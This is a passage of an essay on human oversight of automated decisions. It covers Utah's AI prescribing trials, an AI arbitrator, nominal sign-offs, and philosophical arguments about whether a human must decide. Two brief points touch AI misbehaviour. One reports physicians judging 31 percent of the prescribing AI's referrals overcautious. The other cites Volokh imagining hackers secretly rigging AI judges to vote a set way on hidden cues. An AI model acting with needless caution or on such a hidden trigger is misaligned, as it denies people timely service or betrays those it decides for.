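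TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and in the other 9 percent they wanted more information first, such as a lab result. They thought 31 percent of the referrals were overcautious.

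In every 100 requests, physicians held up six or seven renewals that would have gone straight to the pharmacy if the AI had acted alone. It is hard to tell how much harm this prevented. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update that the reported disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk and that it knew of no serious safety incidents. But in April the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the trial to be suspended, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient.

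A second trial, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further. An app made by Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes one of eight acne creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the physician's role shrinks:

| Patients | What the physician does | Can she stop a bad prescription? |
|---|---|---|
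| First 100 | Reviews each prescription before it goes out | Yes |
| Next 400 | Reviews prescriptions weekly, after they go out | No, but she may limit the harm |
| All later patients | Checks at least 10 percent once a month | No, and she never sees most of them |

Spot checks can still find a recurring fault. If the app made the same mistake with 22 patients, a random 10 percent check would include at least one of them about 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²²), though the physician would also have to recognise the mistake. A mistake that affects only one patient has a 90 percent chance of not being checked.

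Utah has waived the rule that a licensed human must prescribe, but it has kept a clinician's name on each of Nolla's prescriptions, even though no person writes them. A patient who sees the name may reasonably think that this clinician chose the cream, much as van Terheyden could assume that a doctor had considered his blood test.

Utah has approved two more trials. August AI would renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness would plan pelvic floor therapy. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar reduction in oversight for both, but each needs written approval from the regulators before it can reduce human review.

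These trials also have to establish who is responsible for a mistake. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician, so an injured patient might get compensation without proof that a doctor was careless. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar quoted by TechTarget, finds the contract unclear about whether Doctronic is accountable when its errors injure patients.

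### An arbitrator who edits the machine's draft

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution, has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025. AAA-ICDR (2025) announced it for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties have to choose it. The AI assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary, and signs. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*, a law firm's account, says the human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision.

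The tool was still limited to these construction cases in February 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026). Aceris Law reports that the AAA planned to extend it that year to insurance disputes and disputes between insurers and healthcare providers. In May, Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) still described a human reviewing the AI's drafts.

The AAA still has a human in the process, but she now edits the award instead of writing it. Respondents in the British radiology poll were almost evenly split over a similar choice. Parties to an arbitration can at least choose this arrangement, which defendants and benefit claimants usually cannot do. Aceris Law notes that assurances about the tool's fairness rest mostly on confidence in the AAA rather than on independent scrutiny.

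### Which tests would a nominal sign-off pass?

The table compares what five of these arrangements ask of the human.

| Arrangement | Power over the outcome | What she must consider or understand | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, under the 2018 guidelines | Can change the decision | All the relevant data | Competent to change the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can reverse the output or stop the system | The system's limits and its output | Trained and competent in oversight |
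| California, SB 1120 | Makes the decision herself | The patient's history and circumstances, and the provider's recommendation | Licensed, and competent in the clinical issue |
| Utah's Doctronic trial, first stage | Must approve each renewal | The information the AI has gathered | Licensed to prescribe |
| AAA's AI arbitrator | Can revise the award, and signs it | The AI's reasoning and draft award | A human arbitrator |

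Power over the outcome is the easiest test for a nominal sign-off to pass, because anyone whose signature is required can withhold it, at least on paper. But an employee who would be reprimanded for every refusal to sign has much less power than her job description suggests.

A competence requirement is almost as easy to meet if a licence or training certificate counts as proof. Cigna's medical directors would have met it because they were doctors, whether or not they read the claims. SB 1120 requires more than a licence, since a licensed eye surgeon may not be competent to judge a claim about a nerve test.

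A nominal sign-off should fail a requirement to consider the information in the file, because someone who has not opened the file cannot have considered what is in it. The requirement is weaker if the reviewer only has to consider what the machine gives her. A physician in Utah who works from the AI's interview can see that a lab result is missing, but she cannot tell that the patient misunderstood a question unless she contacts the patient herself.

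None of these arrangements appears to set a minimum time for each case. A fixed minimum would be clumsy, since a simple renewal may need thirty seconds and a disputed diagnosis an hour, and a reviewer could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it. But a duty to consider the facts implies enough time to read them. Judge Drozd reasoned similarly about Cigna's doctors.

Most of these requirements are also hard to enforce from outside, because the institution holds the records. A regulator that demanded those records could at least detect files that nobody opened.

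A reviewer who passes every test may still make decisions worse, as most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did. Article 22 and SB 1120 do not require an institution to show that its reviewers improve decisions. Green wants that evidence before a government relies on reviewers.

Utah is at least collecting data on this, since its physicians' disagreements show what would change without their review. But agreement with a physician is an imperfect standard, because the physician may be wrong. The state would have to track patients' outcomes to learn whether the review makes them better off, and it has scheduled most of those measurements for later stages of the trial, when physicians are supposed to be reviewing less.

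## Does legitimate authority require a human decision-maker?

*The right to human decision* reports that jurisdictions governing most of the world's population, including China, the European Union and the United States, have endorsed a right to have a human review important decisions made by algorithms. This shows that the idea is popular, but not that a decision made without a human is illegitimate. The law professor Aziz Huq observed in 2020 that no jurisdiction had clearly justified such a right. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several possible justifications, and numbering the premises of each argument makes it easier to see where it is weakest.

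### A decision-maker who can respond to argument

In a 1978 essay, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that courts differ from other ways of settling a matter in how the people affected take part. People vote in elections and bargain in negotiations, but in court they present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, links this to the rule of law. Unlike a dangerous animal or a derelict house, the people to whom a court applies the law have their own views of what it means and how it bears on them, so the court owes them a hearing.

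A case for human judges based on these ideas would run:

1. A court may legitimately apply the law to someone only if she can put her arguments to a decision-maker who responds to them.
2. Responding to an argument means understanding it, and deciding differently if it is good enough.
3. Only a human can do this.
4. So a court may legitimately apply the law to someone only if a human decides.

Fuller and Waldron were not writing about machines, so the claim that only a human can respond to an argument needs separate support. In *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, Kerr and Mathen (2014) imagine the public discovering that the head of the US Supreme Court is a machine. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they argue that a rule-follower must share the way of life in which the rule has its meaning and treat the rule as binding, as well as produce the answers it requires. They find it hard to imagine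 a machine that never had a childhood meeting the first two conditions.

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) compares two imaginary machine judges. Judge Hal applies legal rules, with instructions for reconciling them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against earlier cases. Volokh thinks that if experts find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, it should not matter that only Hal "follows rules".

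This is persuasive about the result, since an auditor can test whether a machine takes account of what John Smith tells it. But Waldron also thinks that a hearing is a way of treating Smith as a person with a point of view, and no one knows how to test whether a machine, or a bored judge, does that.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, instead questions whether people are entitled to take part in decisions that affect them. Legislatures change people's rights without giving each of them a hearing. Even the US constitutional right to counsel, in his view, mainly protects a defendant's choice of lawyer rather than her own participation. He also doubts that humans show people more respect. A welfare applicant may have to watch a powerful stranger discuss her failings, and users of the therapy chatbot Woebot have found it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". He suspects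 that what remains of the demand may be "little more than an aesthetic preference".

That conclusion is premature. Courts and welfare offices may well humiliate people, but this is also a reason to improve how officials behave. Even if the law often ignores people's interest in being heard, that interest may still carry moral weight. Huq partly concedes this when he calls legal practice only a rough guide to moral value.

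### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect arguments about human accuracy to weaken as machines improve. They therefore offer one that would apply even to a machine that decided better than any human:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to the same kind of judgment themselves.
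2. A machine cannot be a defendant.
3. So a machine should not judge, however good its decisions are.

They call this requirement role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day stand trial themselves. A juror who knows this judges with the thought that, but for luck, she might be the defendant, and her verdict becomes part of how a community governs itself. In their view, a robot judge would meet the requirement only if robots could also be defendants.

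The weakest premise is that judges must be liable to the same judgment, because human judges often aren't. A citizen who rules on deportations does not normally risk deportation, and no adult judge will face a juvenile court. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only that the roles of judge and judged be reversible in some "meaningful sense", which might cover a judge who used to be a child. But the looser this requirement is, the less clear it is why a machine could never meet it indirectly.

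Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) develops an objection of this kind in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. Suppose one of these ends is to discourage cruelty. Legislators who wrote the sentencing rules for a machine would know that it could one day sentence them or their children, so they would have the same reason for restraint as a juror, even though the machine would have none.

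In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) extend their original argument to mercy. They argue that the possibility of changing places makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that no one can automate it even in principle. A machine that shortened every sentence meeting certain conditions would arguably be applying a more lenient rule, not showing mercy. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it, and that even criminal courts now show little of it. Volokh would look for compassion in the judgments rather than in the judges.

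Whether the decision-maker must be human depends on what the defendant wants. A lenient rule applied by a machine is enough if he wants to go home to his children, but not if he wants forgiveness from the community he wronged, because the machine has nothing to forgive and does not belong to that community. The argument for a human decision-maker is therefore strongest for criminal sentences, which express condemnation. It is weaker for bail, which is supposed to depend on risk, and for unemployment benefits.

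### Someone to call to account

Another family of arguments concerns answerability. The legal scholar Frank Michelman wrote in 1977 of the value of telling someone why an official is treating her unfavourably. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which someone must explain her conduct to a forum, such as a court or parliament, that can question her, judge her and impose consequences. Put together, these ideas suggest the following argument:

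1. Nobody may hold authority over others unless she can give her reasons, answer questions about them, and face consequences if they are bad.
2. A machine cannot give its real reasons, and no punishment matters to it.
3. So only a human may hold authority over others.

Humans also struggle to give their real reasons. Volokh points out that a judge often cannot say with confidence why she believed a witness. She has a reaction and then offers an explanation she hopes will persuade. He would require an AI judge to do the same, giving reasons that support its decision without claiming that they caused it.

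Suppose the machine's stated reason for refusing Smith bail is that he has no fixed address, and he proves that he has one. If the machine then produces another reason for the same refusal, his detention never depended on the first. A court could reduce this problem by testing beforehand whether the machine changes its decisions when its stated reasons turn out to be false. It can't run the same test on a judge, who may be just as likely to invent reasons.

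Huq adds that public authorities often decide without giving reasons, as the US Supreme Court does when it declines to hear a case. Even Fuller did not think that adjudication requires reasons. Machine decisions also have some reasons behind them, since designers have already chosen what to predict, which facts to use, and which data to learn from. But these reasons are general, and may explain why the court uses this machine without explaining why Smith is in jail.

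No punishment matters to today's machines, so a human must answer for them, but it doesn't follow that a human must make each decision. If the head of a court service chose the machine, sees its error rates and can withdraw it, she has decisions of her own to answer for. A parliament could question and dismiss her for ignoring reports that the machine was jailing harmless people.

### Government the public can understand

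The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), is concerned with whole systems of government by algorithm. He adapts an objection to rule by experts, that knowing better than other people does not by itself entitle anyone to rule them:

1. Public decision procedures are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them.
2. Relying on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
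3. So relying on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher considers both resisting such systems and adapting to them, and is not confident that either would remove the threat.

Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari make a related argument about publicity, meaning the public's access to the reasons for official decisions, in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (2022):

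1. The decisions of courts and public agencies are democratically legitimate only if they serve the aims of the elected lawmaker, rest on reasons that fit those aims, and make those reasons accessible to the public.
2. Machine learning reaches its results through opaque statistical operations and not through such reasons.
3. So decisions that machine learning determines are not democratically legitimate.

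Both arguments are weakest where they assume that machines are hard to understand, because some machines are easy to follow and human institutions can also be confusing. Huq suspects that a defendant without legal training finds the criminal justice system about as baffling as an algorithm. Some participants in Chen and colleagues' study read a bail story in which anyone could retrace the algorithm's decision on a flowchart. Beckman and his co-authors accept that systems differ. They would ask how far a system replaces decisions that used to rest on accessible reasons, and whether the institutions around it ensure that people still get those reasons.

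A machine could make some political choices more public. Every bail system implies a view of how many harmless people a city may jail to prevent one crime. A legislature could debate that number and write it into an algorithm, whereas each judge now applies her own and may never state it. This benefit disappears if the system is a trade secret, as SCHUFA's credit scoring partly was.

Transparency does not remove a further democratic worry, which is about power. If one program decided every bail case, a government could change all the decisions overnight by changing the program. To do the same with several hundred judges, it would need most of them to cooperate. Volokh, who favours AI judges in principle, imagines hackers secretly reprogramming a Supreme Court of machines to vote their way whenever certain cues appear in a case. Greater accuracy makes this problem worse because it gives people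 more reason to use the program everywhere.

Huq accepts that human decisions can have benefits beyond the individual case. They can spread authority among more people, and they leave room for the law to develop. But he thinks a right that individuals exercise one at a time is an unreliable way to secure these benefits, and that other institutions might secure them better. This is a good objection to an individual right, but it has less force against keeping a body of working judges, which would be one of those institutions.

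### Huq's case against a right to a human

Huq begins by narrowing the question. Humans design every machine, so a right to "some" human involvement would guarantee nothing. The right must mean that a human steps in after the machine has classified someone. His argument is then:

1. A right to a human decision is a right to have a human reconsider what a machine has decided about you.
2. Such a right would need support from accuracy, from the interests of the person affected, from the state's duty to decide in a proper way, or from benefits to society.
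3. None of these supports it in general.
4. So there is no general right to a human decision.

Huq tests his argument on a case that seems to support a right to a human decision. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance when an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that one mistake does not make a system unjust, since criminal trials also convict some innocent people. In his view, the important question is whether the system was flawed, and the remedy is to repair it for everyone.

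If people like Taylor can appeal to a human, people with bad claims, whom Huq calls the "Elizabeth Taylors", will appeal too. A reviewer cannot easily tell the two groups apart, and the decision to appeal may depend more on money and education than on the merits of the claim.

An invented example shows how appeals to a human reviewer could raise the number of errors. A machine refuses 1,000 applications for housing, 50 of them wrongly. Half of those 50 applicants appeal, as do a fifth of the other 950, which makes 25 justified appeals and 190 unjustified ones. If the reviewer grants 60 percent of the justified appeals and 10 percent of the unjustified ones, she corrects 15 errors and makes 19 new ones. Whether the appeals were worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Leaving a qualified family without housing may be worse than housing one that does not qualify, though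 Huq points out that the second family may take the place of a needier one.

His main historical evidence comes from US federal sentencing, where judges once had to follow guidelines that he regards as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges also did worse than their algorithm, although the child protection workers probably improved on theirs.

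Huq gives more weight to the complaint that machines judge people by statistics about others. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who knows only this can reasonably bet that it is blue now, but would make the same bet if it were red, whereas someone who looks at the screen has evidence that depends on its actual colour. Punishing people on statistics alone would not deter crime, since obeying the law would not change the evidence against them. This is a reason not to convict on such evidence. It matters less for predictions, such as assessing risk in a bail case, and a machine can also use evidence about the individual.

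Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. The machine would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards. He leaves its compliance with due process, privacy and equality for later work. As it stands, this is a modest protection, because standards may be poor across a whole industry.

More importantly, Huq applies his argument only to frequent decisions with plenty of past data, and excludes those with a moral component, which he did not expect machines to handle in the foreseeable future. Refusing bail, for example, requires both a prediction and a judgment about how much risk justifies jail. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that the technology has changed dramatically since he wrote. Language models now produce moral arguments, so excluding moral decisions needs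 a better reason than machines' inability to handle them. Solove and Matsumi (2023) begin to provide one in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, arguing that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of human and machine flaws leaves out.

Huq acknowledges the other limit in a footnote. Some people hold that a state is legitimate only if citizens take part personally in decisions about them. Huq finds this view uncompelling, but says he cannot fully answer it because he offers no complete theory of the state's legitimacy. His case that authority never depends on human review is therefore weaker than his strong case that such review often fails to improve decisions.

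### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Volokh goes further than Huq, because he would in principle let machines decide moral and legal questions as well:

1. What matters in a judge is the quality of her decisions and the opinions that justify them.
2. Experts can compare that quality without knowing who wrote which opinion.
3. A machine may one day do at least as well in such a comparison as the average judge.
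4. We should then accept it as a judge.

Volokh calls the comparison the Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, would read opinions by an AI and by, say, ten human judges, and decide which ones persuaded them. The AI would only have to match the average of the people it would replace. To test how well an AI decides questions of fact, he proposes using recordings of testimony from cases where the organisers know who was telling the truth.

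An AI judge of this kind would write the best opinion it could for every possible result, then choose among them. Let M(r) be the most persuasive opinion for result r, and P its persuasiveness to the panel. The AI would choose:

the result r for which P(M(r)) is highest

Persuasiveness is a risky substitute for correctness because a sufficiently skilled machine might persuade the panel of either result. The test would then show only that the machine argues well. Volokh replies that retired judges have decades of experience in resisting manipulation, but they gained that experience with human lawyers. A safer test would show the panel the machine's best opinion for each side.

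The larger difficulty is that being right does not give anyone the authority to sentence people. Volokh compares the AI judge to a junior lawyer whose firm makes her a partner once her drafts no longer need checking. But however good her drafts are, the existing partners still have to appoint her. He accepts something similar for courts, as he thinks AI judges would generally need constitutional amendments with very broad support. The AI judge's authority would then come from the public, which would grant it because of the AI's test results.

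If that is right, the case for human judges cannot rest only on machines' lack of ability. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on humans most strongly where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works in fields such as health care and transport. The arguments about role-reversal and mercy could explain some of this insistence, but not for medical scans, because they concern the power to condemn and punish.

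### An appeal to a human, or a human who signs

Imagine two cities that use the same machine to decide bail. It hears each defendant, answers his arguments, gives reasons he can follow, and makes fewer mistakes than the judges it replaced. In the first city, anyone denied bail can appeal at once to a human judge, who reconsiders the case from scratch and may release him. In the second, no one can appeal, but a judge signs every order the machine proposes without reading it.

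Real proposals resemble both cities. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes tiered systems, where AI handles low-level complaints, and systems where AI assists a judge as a permanent law clerk would. The second city uses AI as a clerk in this way, but its judge no longer decides the cases.

| What the argument requires | City with an appeal | City with a signature |
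|---|---|---|
| A decision-maker who responds to argument (Fuller, Waldron) | Met for anyone who appeals, and for everyone if machines can respond | Met only if machines can respond |
| A judge who could be the defendant (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson) | Met on appeal | Met on paper, by someone who does not judge |
| Someone who can explain the decision and face consequences (Michelman, Bovens) | Met on appeal, and otherwise only for the system as a whole | The judge can face consequences but cannot explain |
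| Decisions the public can understand and influence (Danaher, Beckman and co-authors) | Depends on how open the system is | Harder to meet, because the signature misleads people about who decides |
| A well-calibrated machine (Huq) | Met, though appeals may add errors | Met |
| Opinions as good as an average judge's (Volokh) | Met | Met |

The second city fully satisfies only Huq and Volokh, who see no general need for a human, and it would satisfy them equally well without the judge. Most of the arguments for a human require her to listen, to explain, or to judge as someone who might change places with the defendant, and a judge who signs unread orders does none of these. Role-reversibility comes closest to an exception, since she could one day be arrested. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value that possibility for its effect on judging, which the machine does here.

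A judge who signs a machine's orders to jail people may still serve two purposes. Her signature makes the orders legally valid where the law lets only judges jail people. She could also stop signing if a new government used the machine to jail its opponents, provided she noticed. That is a weak safeguard against concentrated power, but it is more than a city would have if it abolished her post.

Nevada planned something between the two cities for appeals over unemployment benefits. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes a description of the plan, under which AI would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and draft a ruling. A human referee would review the draft and sign it if she agreed, which was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If she disagreed, she would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy.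 A referee under pressure would therefore have good reasons to agree, and an applicant who asked why she lost would get the AI's analysis under the referee's name.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system, when it matters just as much whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. The two cities differ in this respect, since an appeal lets Smith challenge the refusal, while the signature involves a human he cannot reach.

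The first city also keeps human authority, since a human has the last word for everyone who asks. Someone who thinks the city legitimate might change her mind if it abolished the appeal. But many people never appeal, and the city fails them if every defendant is entitled to a judge who could change places with him. If defendants are entitled only to the chance to have such a judge, the appeal is enough, as long as it is quick, free and simple to use.

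### When public demand is a reason to supply a human

None of these arguments depends on public opinion, but it may still matter. Volokh allows that if people do not accept a kind of judging as legitimate, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if their view is irrational. Courts depend on people turning up, telling the truth and obeying orders they dislike. If people stopped doing so because of machine judges, even for bad reasons, it would be sensible to keep human judges. However, experiments with short stories provide little evidence about how people would behave.

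A people may also have a right to choose its own institutions, including ones that work a little less well. A vote for human judges deserves respect for that reason, but a poll favoring them deserves less because respondents have not debated the costs or taken responsibility for the result.

Meeting the demand for a human decision-maker can do serious harm. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at identifying defective water pipes. The city went back to having people decide, and they found far fewer defective pipes. Residents may have had reasons to distrust whoever ran the tool. But whether a pipe is defective is a question of fact, and answering it doesn't require hearing arguments or showing mercy, so none of the arguments for a human decision-maker applies. The demand therefore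 gave the city a reason to explain the tool better, but hardly any reason to abandon it.

Such a demand differs from familiar kinds of prejudice in who is wronged when an institution gives in to it. If a town refused to accept women as judges, a court that gave in would wrong the women it turned away. Turning away today's machines presumably doesn't wrong the machines, but it can wrong people who receive worse decisions as a result, such as a family whose bad pipe stays in the ground. Their objection grows stronger with every error the human adds, and stronger still if they never wanted a human to decide.

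A person's wishes about their own case should count for more than a majority's wishes about other people's. If Smith asks for a human judge, knowing that the machine makes fewer mistakes, he takes the extra risk himself. When voters insist that every defendant have a human judge, they impose that risk on defendants who might have preferred the machine. Most of the experiments measure what people want for strangers.

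Some demands also rest on beliefs that information could change. For example, most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the machine for a child's operation once they saw that it succeeded more often than the doctor. Someone who wants a human decision-maker only because she thinks humans make fewer mistakes has no complaint if a court shows her that humans make more. But if she believes that only a member of the community may condemn another, she holds a moral view that accuracy figures can't refute. Others can reasonably share that view, and a state that claims to govern in her name owes her an answer, though it need not agree with her.

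If public demand for a human decision-maker is a reason to provide one, it is a reason to provide what people actually want. In the city where a judge signs the orders, residents accept them because they assume the judge has read them, so the orders fail David Beetham's test that authority be justified by people's own beliefs. If a city instead announced that its judges spend one minute on each case, and people still wanted them there, as many participants in the court study seem to, a one-minute review would be what they had asked for.

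Public belief can also change. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, predict that using AI in courts will change what the public values in judging. Volokh is encouraged that Americans' approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26 percent in 1969 to 60 percent in 1978. He concludes that a hostile first reaction is a poor reason to dismiss AI judges.

Later acceptance would not prove that the first reaction was mistaken, though, since people can also get used to a loss. People who feared fertility treatment could eventually see from the children whether their fears had come true. But if machine judges never showed mercy, a generation that had known no other courts might not notice its absence.

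## Will public demand for humans slow the delegation of decisions to advanced AI?

Institutions delegate decisions to machines mostly to cut costs and decide faster. Public demand for a human slows them only if people can make delegation illegal, unprofitable or unworkable. People can try to do this as voters, customers, members of a profession that controls who may do the work, or subjects of a decision who refuse to comply.

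| Channel | What it can stop | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and legislation | Machine decisions that a statute reserves for a human | Uses the statute leaves out, and reviews that nobody checks |
| Customers who go elsewhere | Automation that customers notice and can avoid | Hidden automation, and decisions by courts, benefit offices and employers' insurers |
| Professions | Machines doing work that requires a licence | Professionals who approve a machine's work unread, and people who skip the professional |
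| Refusal to comply | Orders that people have to carry out | Decisions that take effect by themselves, such as a refused claim |

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. But about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, so most people have no party to reward for acting on the issue. In the September poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

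"Human control" is also a loose requirement. A government that can switch off its benefits software controls it in one sense, even if no official ever looks at a claim. Lawmakers have moved in different directions. California reserves some insurance decisions for clinicians, while Britain and Utah now allow more automation than before.

Customers have more power over a therapist than over an insurer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* describes "preference limits" on automation, which exist because people may want a human to provide certain services. This preference is effective if customers can see who serves them and can leave. When Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test, the refusal carried a doctor's signature, so he could not easily see who had made the decision. He also could not easily switch insurers, because his insurance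 came through his employer.

Professions can block a machine through licensing rules, but governments can change or waive them. Utah, for example, began a second AI prescribing trial after its Medical Licensing Board asked it to suspend the first.

Refusal to comply is the hardest channel to measure. According to Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026), 29 percent of employees in an April survey admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Some refused to use the tools or deliberately did poor work to make AI look ineffective. But the survey, which an AI vendor helped to run, also counted putting company information into unapproved AI tools, which is hardly resistance to AI. Only 30 percent of those who admitted to sabotage, or about 9 percent of all respondents, gave fear for their jobs as their main motive. The survey does not show that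 many workers refuse to carry out an AI's decisions.

### Which occupations people would hand over

In *Performance or Principle*, a 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard asked how much opposition to using AI in jobs would remain if AI became better and cheaper than people. They had 2,357 US adults rate a sample of occupations from a list of 940, first with current AI in mind and then imagining this better, cheaper AI. They also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is inherently wrong whatever the benefits. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the study in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

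In SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), participants supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with current AI and 58 percent with better, cheaper AI. The other 42 percent, which included nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers, lacked public support for automation even under the most favourable assumptions.

Opposition was strongest for about 12 percent of occupations, which participants thought it morally repugnant to automate. *Are some applications of AI repugnant* (2026) lists some of the scores, which run from 1 to 7 and are rounded here:

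| Job that AI would take over | Average repugnance |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.9 |
| Childcare worker | 5.9 |
| Marriage or family therapist | 5.6 |
| Hearing officer or administrative law judge | 5.6 |
| Athlete | 5.5 |
| Transportation planner | 2.4 |
| File clerk | 2.2 |

Most of the high-scoring occupations involve care, faith or performance. The exception is hearing officers, who decide matters such as whether someone gets unemployment benefits. Their score suggests that many people object to a machine judge on principle, and would still object however accurate it became.

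The exact order of the occupations means little. The study collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation, so each score probably has a margin of error of more than half a point. But the gap of almost three and a half points between hearing officers and file clerks is too large to be due to chance.

Opposition slows automation only in occupations where AI could otherwise do the work. Friis and Riley call the occupations where this happens "moral friction zones", and their examples include school psychologists and fraud examiners. They found that occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionately many White and female workers. Protecting these occupations could therefore widen racial and economic inequality while narrowing the gap between men and women.

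The survey asked about whole occupations, and a person could be happy to automate a loan clerk's job but still want a human to review a refused loan. Consistent with this, participants in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable* (2025) found it less acceptable for AI to make hiring decisions without human review than for a company to replace a worker because AI does the job more efficiently. The 58 percent may therefore overstate how willing people are to let machines decide about other people.

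Friis and Riley's survey may also overstate public acceptance of automation because they did not ask people about automating their own jobs. Riley expects that some will be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening".

Friis and Riley cite genetically modified crops, nuclear power and embryonic stem cell research as technologies that public resistance held back. These were easier to oppose than automated decisions are. Opponents of a nuclear plant know where it is, whereas an insurer can automate its refusals with a software update that no policyholder notices.

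### What people say and what they do

People's use of AI can seem to contradict their opinions of it. In the Ohio State poll of January 2026, 42 percent of respondents were open to AI in care, down from 52 percent. But HealthDay (2026) reports that 51 percent of the 1,007 respondents had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional.

If both figures describe all adults, at least 9 percent (51 − 42) made such a decision but are not open to AI in their care, and the true share could be much larger. However, the 51 percent may cover only AI users, since the title of SSRS's report on the poll begins "Among those who use AI". In that case, the share could be zero.

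Even someone who gave both answers might be consistent. A woman who asks a chatbot about a rash and decides to stay at home has made the decision herself, and she can ignore the advice. She might reasonably object if a hospital let the same software decide whether to see her. In this poll, 62 percent used AI to understand their symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, and 25 percent used it to compare treatments or help choose one. These people may bypass a doctor, but they still make the decisions themselves.

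This limits the professional channel, because a licensing board cannot stop a patient from acting on a chatbot's advice. The problem of nominal sign-off also arises at home, since a patient who does whatever the chatbot suggests contributes no more judgement than a doctor who signs a refusal without reading it.

Ravi Tripathi, chief informatics officer at Ohio State's medical centre, blames the fall in openness to AI on disappointment after early hype and expects a recovery within two to five years. His forecast is a guess, but if he is right, hospitals will face less pressure from patients just as their AI becomes more capable.

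What workers say they want from AI also differs from how AI is used. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked US workers which of their tasks they wanted AI to take over, then compared the answers with use of the Claude chatbot in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of use. Some of these occupations may employ few people, and early users of one chatbot were not typical workers. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about predicting what people will delegate from what they say they want to delegate.

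### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. He argued that it would reduce corruption by limiting human discretion over public contracts, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Machines appeal to people who expect officials to be biased against them for the same reason.

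Diella had much less independence than its title implied. It had started as a chatbot on the government's website, and Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* reports that political responsibility for it stayed with Rama. In December 2025, prosecutors put the head of the agency behind Diella and her deputy under house arrest, accusing them of steering contracts to favoured companies. If the charges are true, a government that moves decisions from officials to an AI system can still leave corrupt officials in charge of that system.

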